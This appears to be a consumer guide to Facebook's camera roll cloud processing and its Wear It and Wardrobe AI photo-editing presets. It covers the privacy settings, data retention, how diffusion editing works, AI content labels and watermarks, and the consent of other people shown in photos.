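If the page is hard to find, you can also reach it by starting a new story, tapping the settings cog and choosing "Camera roll settings".

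The phone's own settings can block Facebook from the photo library altogether. Which?'s *Facebook could be accessing your photos* gives the steps:

- **iPhone:** Settings > Privacy & Security > Photos > Facebook > None.
- **Android:** Settings > Apps > Facebook > Permissions > Photos and videos > Don't allow. The names vary between brands.

Blocking all access may be inconvenient, because Facebook also uses this permission when someone picks a photo to post. Android 14 and later versions let users give an app access to only the photos they select.

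It makes sense to turn off cloud processing in Facebook before changing the phone's permission. Changing the permission prevents new uploads, but Meta has tied the removal of old ones to turning off the Facebook setting.

### What happens to pictures already uploaded

Nguyen reported that during the 2025 test, turning off cloud processing also made Meta start removing unpublished photos from its servers after 30 days. Jikguard, citing CNET, gives the same period and adds that users can confirm the deletion only by downloading their Facebook account data. *Meta AI edits your camera roll for better Facebook posts* (Knutsson, 2025) includes the further step of clearing saved files under "Your Facebook Information" in Settings.

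This information dates from 2025. Meta's 2026 announcements about the feature don't include a deletion period, so users may want to download their account data about five weeks after switching the feature off and check whether any unpublished pictures remain.

Meta has not published a maximum storage time for people who leave the feature on. Some coverage suggests that Meta keeps their pictures for more than 30 days, but this may be a misunderstanding. The statement Nguyen quotes, that themed suggestions "may include media that is older than 30 days", seems to describe the age of the photos, not how long Meta stores them.

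Switching off doesn't remove a collage that the user has published, or undo any training that has already used it.

### The objections and Meta's replies

The first objection is that the upload continues after a person taps Allow. Someone may agree while thinking about holiday pictures, then photograph a passport six months later, and that photo could be uploaded too. Proton, which sells a rival photo storage service, warns that identity documents, medical records and intimate pictures are at risk.

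Meta replies that users can turn the feature off at any time, that only they see the suggestions, and that it doesn't use the pictures to target ads. These assurances are useful, but they don't stop Meta from receiving a copy of the passport. Malwarebytes' *Facebook wants to look at your entire camera roll for “AI restyling”* notes that Facebook reserves the right to have people review content, sometimes through outside companies, and found nothing in Meta's messages that exempts camera roll photos. That doesn't show that anyone has looked at these photos, but people other than the user could have access to them even if only the user sees the suggestions on Facebook.

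The second objection is that other people in the photos, such as a child or a dinner guest, can't give or refuse permission, because only the phone's owner has access to Meta's controls. Malwarebytes asks how the exclusion of Illinois and Texas can work if a user from another state uploads pictures of friends in Chicago or Austin. Meta's public replies don't address this. Other cloud photo services also hold pictures of people who never agreed, but Nguyen notes that Google explicitly rules out training its generative models on personal data from Google Photos. Meta's promise has exceptions, which the phone's owner can trigger for everyone in a picture.

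Meta's AI terms also allow it to analyse facial features, but Knutsson writes that Meta doesn't use the uploads for facial recognition. Both can be true, because software can find a face and judge whether the eyes are open without identifying the person. Outsiders can't easily check how far the analysis goes. A collage of one particular friend would be difficult to make without comparing faces.

The feature's short history gives some support to the worry that its terms may change. In June 2025 Meta said it was not training AI models on these pictures but would not say whether it might later. By October it had added the exceptions for editing and sharing. In Meta's defence, it published the new condition when it launched the feature more widely, and people who don't edit or share anything have the same stated protection from AI training as before.

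Later changes to Meta's AI terms may be hard to trace. BusinessGhana reports that Meta keeps no record of older versions and that the Internet Archive, which stores copies of web pages, had not properly saved them either. Anyone who opts in can take screenshots of the prompt and the terms to keep a record of what Meta promised that day.

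## Changing clothes, hair and accessories in a photo

The photo presets work on a single picture that the user picks. Someone who wants to appear in his team's jersey, for example, could start a Facebook story, add a photo of himself, tap the AI Edit icon and select Wear It. To change his profile picture instead, he would go to the picture, tap "Restyle profile picture with AI" and select Wardrobe. Meta doesn't explain whether both menus offer the same outfits, or whether he can also type his own request. The tools launched in the mobile app, and Dataconomy found no information about a web version.

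"Restyle" is also the name of an older tool, which Meta (2026) introduced in February for Facebook Stories and Memories. It changes the look of a whole image. Users can choose a style such as anime, a type of lighting or a beach backdrop, or describe what they want. A jersey edit is supposed to look like a real photograph, so errors stand out more than they would in an anime portrait, and a good result is easier to mistake for a real picture.

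### How an AI edit works

Meta has not published how the presets work. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image* (2026) describes the presets in the Meta AI app as "suggested prompts", so choosing a preset probably gives the model a written instruction, such as "replace the coat with a red team jersey and keep everything else the same".

Many AI editors first mark the area to change, called a mask, which in this case covers the coat. A generative model then fills it in. One common type is the diffusion model. Developers add random speckles, called noise, to photos and train the model to estimate that noise so that software can subtract it. To edit the man's photo, the software replaces the coat with noise and removes the noise in steps. The instruction guides each step towards a jersey, and the pixels around the mask show where his shoulders are and where the light comes from.

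The software then combines the new picture with the old one, pixel by pixel:

final pixel = M × new pixel + (1 − M) × original pixel

M is 1 on the chest, where only the new jersey should appear, and 0 on the face, which stays unchanged. Along the collar, M can take values in between to avoid a hard edge. For example, if M is 0.5 at a point where the new pixel has a brightness of 200 and the original has 100, the final brightness is 150.

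This protects the face only if the mask is accurate. If the mask misses the woollen cuffs of the original garment, they stay in the picture on the new jersey, and if it includes the chin, the model can redraw the chin.

Other editors use no mask. They give the model the photo and the instruction together, and the model generates a whole new picture. This handles side effects better, such as the slight red tint a red shirt casts on the neck. But the model also has to redraw the face and background, and it can change them by accident.

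Many models work on a compressed version of the photo to save computing time, which makes small faces particularly prone to distortion. Stable Diffusion, a widely used model from 2022, turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels, which contains 192 colour values, into four numbers. A face that fills the photo covers thousands of blocks, but a face 40 pixels wide in a group photo is only five blocks across, so the model has to estimate much of its detail when it rebuilds the image.

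### Where edits tend to go wrong

Lettering and logos are difficult because they have one correct form, whereas fabric can fold in many believable ways. A player's surname has one spelling, and a club's crest has a fixed design. Newer models are much better at text but still make mistakes. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026) includes a demonstration of Muse Image, the company's own image model, in which a formula on a draft magazine page lacks its division slash. The model then detects the error and corrects it.

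Muse Image can combine a person from one picture with clothing from another, so a picture of the real jersey would help it reproduce the crest. Meta has not disclosed whether the Facebook presets supply such a picture for each jersey or rely on what the model learned in training.

Hands are hard to edit around because fingers are small, overlap and bend in many ways. If the man is holding a mug in front of his coat, the software has to fit the jersey around his fingers and the handle, and may merge two fingers or erase part of the mug. For its animated profile pictures, Meta recommends a photo of one person facing the camera, with a clearly visible face and nothing in their hands, which is sensible for a clothing edit too.

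A winter coat also hides the body underneath, so the model has to generate the width of the arms and the shape of the waist, and it may make the man look slimmer or more muscular than he is. A tattoo on his neck could vanish. Changing a hairstyle can move the hairline or narrow the face, and removing glasses requires generating the skin behind the frames. People may miss these changes when the result flatters them, so it helps to compare the edit with the original at full size before posting.

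These are weaknesses of AI image editing in general, not documented faults in Wear It or Wardrobe. Johnson's tests for The Verge covered the search tab, and Meta does not appear to have published test results for the presets.

### Which model does the editing

Meta has not named the image model behind the presets. Its June announcement describes Muse Spark as the model that powers Meta AI in general. Muse Spark can interpret a photo, but it may not be the model that generates the jersey.

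Muse Image came out on 7 July, three weeks after the presets. Quartz (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Meta AI had until then relied on outside suppliers, including Midjourney and Black Forest Labs, to generate images. One of their models may therefore have powered the presets at launch, although CNBC's report was about the Meta AI assistant, not the presets.

In July Meta described Muse Image as "coming soon to Facebook". As of early December, it does not appear to have confirmed that the model has arrived there or that the presets use it. If they do, the edits have probably improved. On 5 July Muse Image ranked second for single-image editing on Arena, a site where people vote for the output they prefer from competing models. The Decoder reported that only OpenAI's GPT Image 2 ranked higher. These votes are a good guide to overall quality but a weaker test of likeness, because a stranger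 can miss a small change to a face that the person's friends would notice at once.

### Other people in the picture

A man can agree to an edit of his own photo, but if his sister is standing next to him, Wear It might also put her in a team jersey she may not want. Meta's announcement contains no rule about photos of other people and no way for them to refuse.

Meta's *Generative AI Editing Disclosures*, which covers AI photo editing on Instagram, requires users to promise not to edit any photo "in which a person other than you appears". Meta's *AI Disclosures* (2024) sets a similar condition for a feature that generates new pictures of the user. Neither document mentions Wear It or Wardrobe, so it is unclear whether Facebook users make the same promise. If they do, editing a photo that includes the sister would break it, even if she had agreed to the edit.

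A promise also gives little protection if nobody checks it. For the feature that generates pictures of the user, Meta compares the supplied photos with live ones taken during setup to verify that they show the same person (Meta, 2025). In the Meta AI app and Vibes, people can choose who may put them in AI images, with options ranging from "Only me" to "Everyone" (Meta, *How to create images and videos of yourself or others*). Meta hasn't said that either the identity check or the consent setting applies to the Facebook presets.

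Muse Image, part of Meta AI, briefly let people create pictures from someone else's public Instagram account without their consent. The feature was unpopular, and Meta withdrew it on 10 July, three days after introducing it, admitting that it had "missed the mark". Account owners no longer need the opt-out switch that came with it. Meta did not withdraw Facebook's presets, which are separate.

Despite the withdrawal, anyone can still save a friend's photo and choose it in Stories. Asking the friend first is the only dependable safeguard, especially for a change that carries meaning, such as a religious head covering or a political slogan on a cap.

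### Whether Facebook labels the result

Facebook may label the jersey picture as AI-made, but Meta doesn't guarantee it. The table summarizes Meta's rules for ordinary images, which come from a help page that predates the June release. Ads have separate rules.

| Image | What triggers a label | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Made or edited with Meta's AI tools | Sharing it as a post, story, reel or thread | "May" get an automatic label, or in some cases a visible watermark |
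| Made with another company's AI | A signal in the file that Meta can read | "AI info" on the post |
| Edited with another company's AI | A signal in the file that Meta can read | Only in the post's options menu |
| AI-made or edited, with no readable signal | The user adds a label | "AI info" |

Meta can require people to label photorealistic video and realistic audio, and may penalize those who don't. The requirement does not apply to still images, even lifelike ones, so the man can post his jersey photo without a label and not break any labelling rule.

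Meta's list of posts, stories, reels and threads does not include profile pictures. A profile picture edited with Wardrobe might get a label if Facebook announces it in a post, but not where it appears in miniature beside the user's comments. Meta has not explained whether it labels the miniature.

The position of the label matters too. In September 2024, Meta moved the label into the post's menu for content that AI had only edited, according to PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). This is arguably reasonable for small edits, such as removing a speck of dust, but a change of clothes can alter what a picture appears to prove, and few people will look in a menu. People rarely act even on labels they can see. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) reports that over 29 days in October 2024, Facebook users saw "AI info" labels more than 380 billion times and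 tapped or otherwise acted on them about 26 million times, or roughly once for every 15,000 views.

Labels can also disappear when a picture leaves Meta's apps. Meta AI marks an image as AI-made in the file's metadata, hidden text that also stores details such as the date. A screenshot normally loses all of this metadata. In tests that the publication Indicator ran in March 2026, Instagram recognized some Meta AI images that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not, according to a summary by IPTC, the organization behind the metadata standard that Meta uses. Pinterest recognized them through the metadata. The tests came before the Facebook presets.

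Meta has a sturdier method called Content Seal, which puts an invisible watermark in the image. Meta says the watermark survives cropping, compression and screenshots, and the company has previewed a tool for detecting it. In July, Meta mentioned the watermark only for Muse Image pictures from the Meta AI app and website, so a jersey photo made on Facebook may not have one. A caption such as "AI jersey, real fan" is simpler, but it gets lost if someone copies only the picture.

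### What Meta may do with the picture

A photo submitted for editing probably counts as a prompt. Gizmodo quotes Meta's privacy policy as including "media" among the prompts people send to its AI features. Meta may therefore use the man's photo as it uses questions to Meta AI, even if he dislikes the jersey and closes the app.

How Meta treats his face is less certain. According to the Instagram disclosure, the editing software may collect the location, orientation and shape of facial features. Meta says it can't identify anyone from this information, uses it only to make the edit and promptly deletes it. This promise covers the facial measurements, not the photo. Meta's broader AI terms, quoted in the 2025 article *Facebook is asking to use Meta AI on photos*, let it "retain and use" personal information people share with its AI.

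Meta's disclosures for generated pictures of the user include a waiver of legal claims under the biometric privacy laws of Illinois and Texas. Meta has not made clear whether people who use Wear It or Wardrobe also accept that waiver. If an outside company's model does the editing, it is also unknown whether the photo goes to that company or stays on Meta's servers.

### Limits on sexualised and deceptive edits

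Meta's June announcement lists no safeguards for the presets. The nearest published rules cover editing in the Meta AI and Vibes apps. Meta applies its Community Standards, the rules on what people may post, to interactions with its AI. If someone shares a generated image that breaks the standards, Meta may remove the image and restrict or disable the account. The standards also cover Facebook posts, so Meta could remove a sexualised edit made with Wear It.

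But removal comes after the harm has started. A person could save a humiliating edit of a classmate and send it through another company's app, where Meta can't delete it. Blocking such edits from being made would be more effective. Meta may do this, but it has not described any such check for the presets or said how they treat swimwear, underwear or photos of children.

A fixed menu offers some protection because users who can only choose from Meta's outfits can't ask the software to remove clothing. A free-text tool has to recognize and refuse that request however it is worded. This protection applies only if Wear It and Wardrobe accept no typed instructions. It also does little against deception, since a team jersey that is harmless in a joke between friends could make a referee look biased if someone added it to their photo before a final.

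Meta relies heavily on labels to deal with deceptive images, and its Oversight Board considers its efforts inadequate. The board, which reviews Meta's decisions on content, made seven recommendations in March 2026 after a case about a fabricated war video. In May, Meta declined the one calling for a separate set of rules on AI-generated content, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Mansour, the board's co-chair. Meta reported that it had partly carried out three others and was exploring better detection and stronger watermarks. Mansour also argued that misleading AI content isn't by itself enough reason to restrict expression. Under that approach, a fake picture of someone in a jersey might get a label and stay online unless it threatened real harm.
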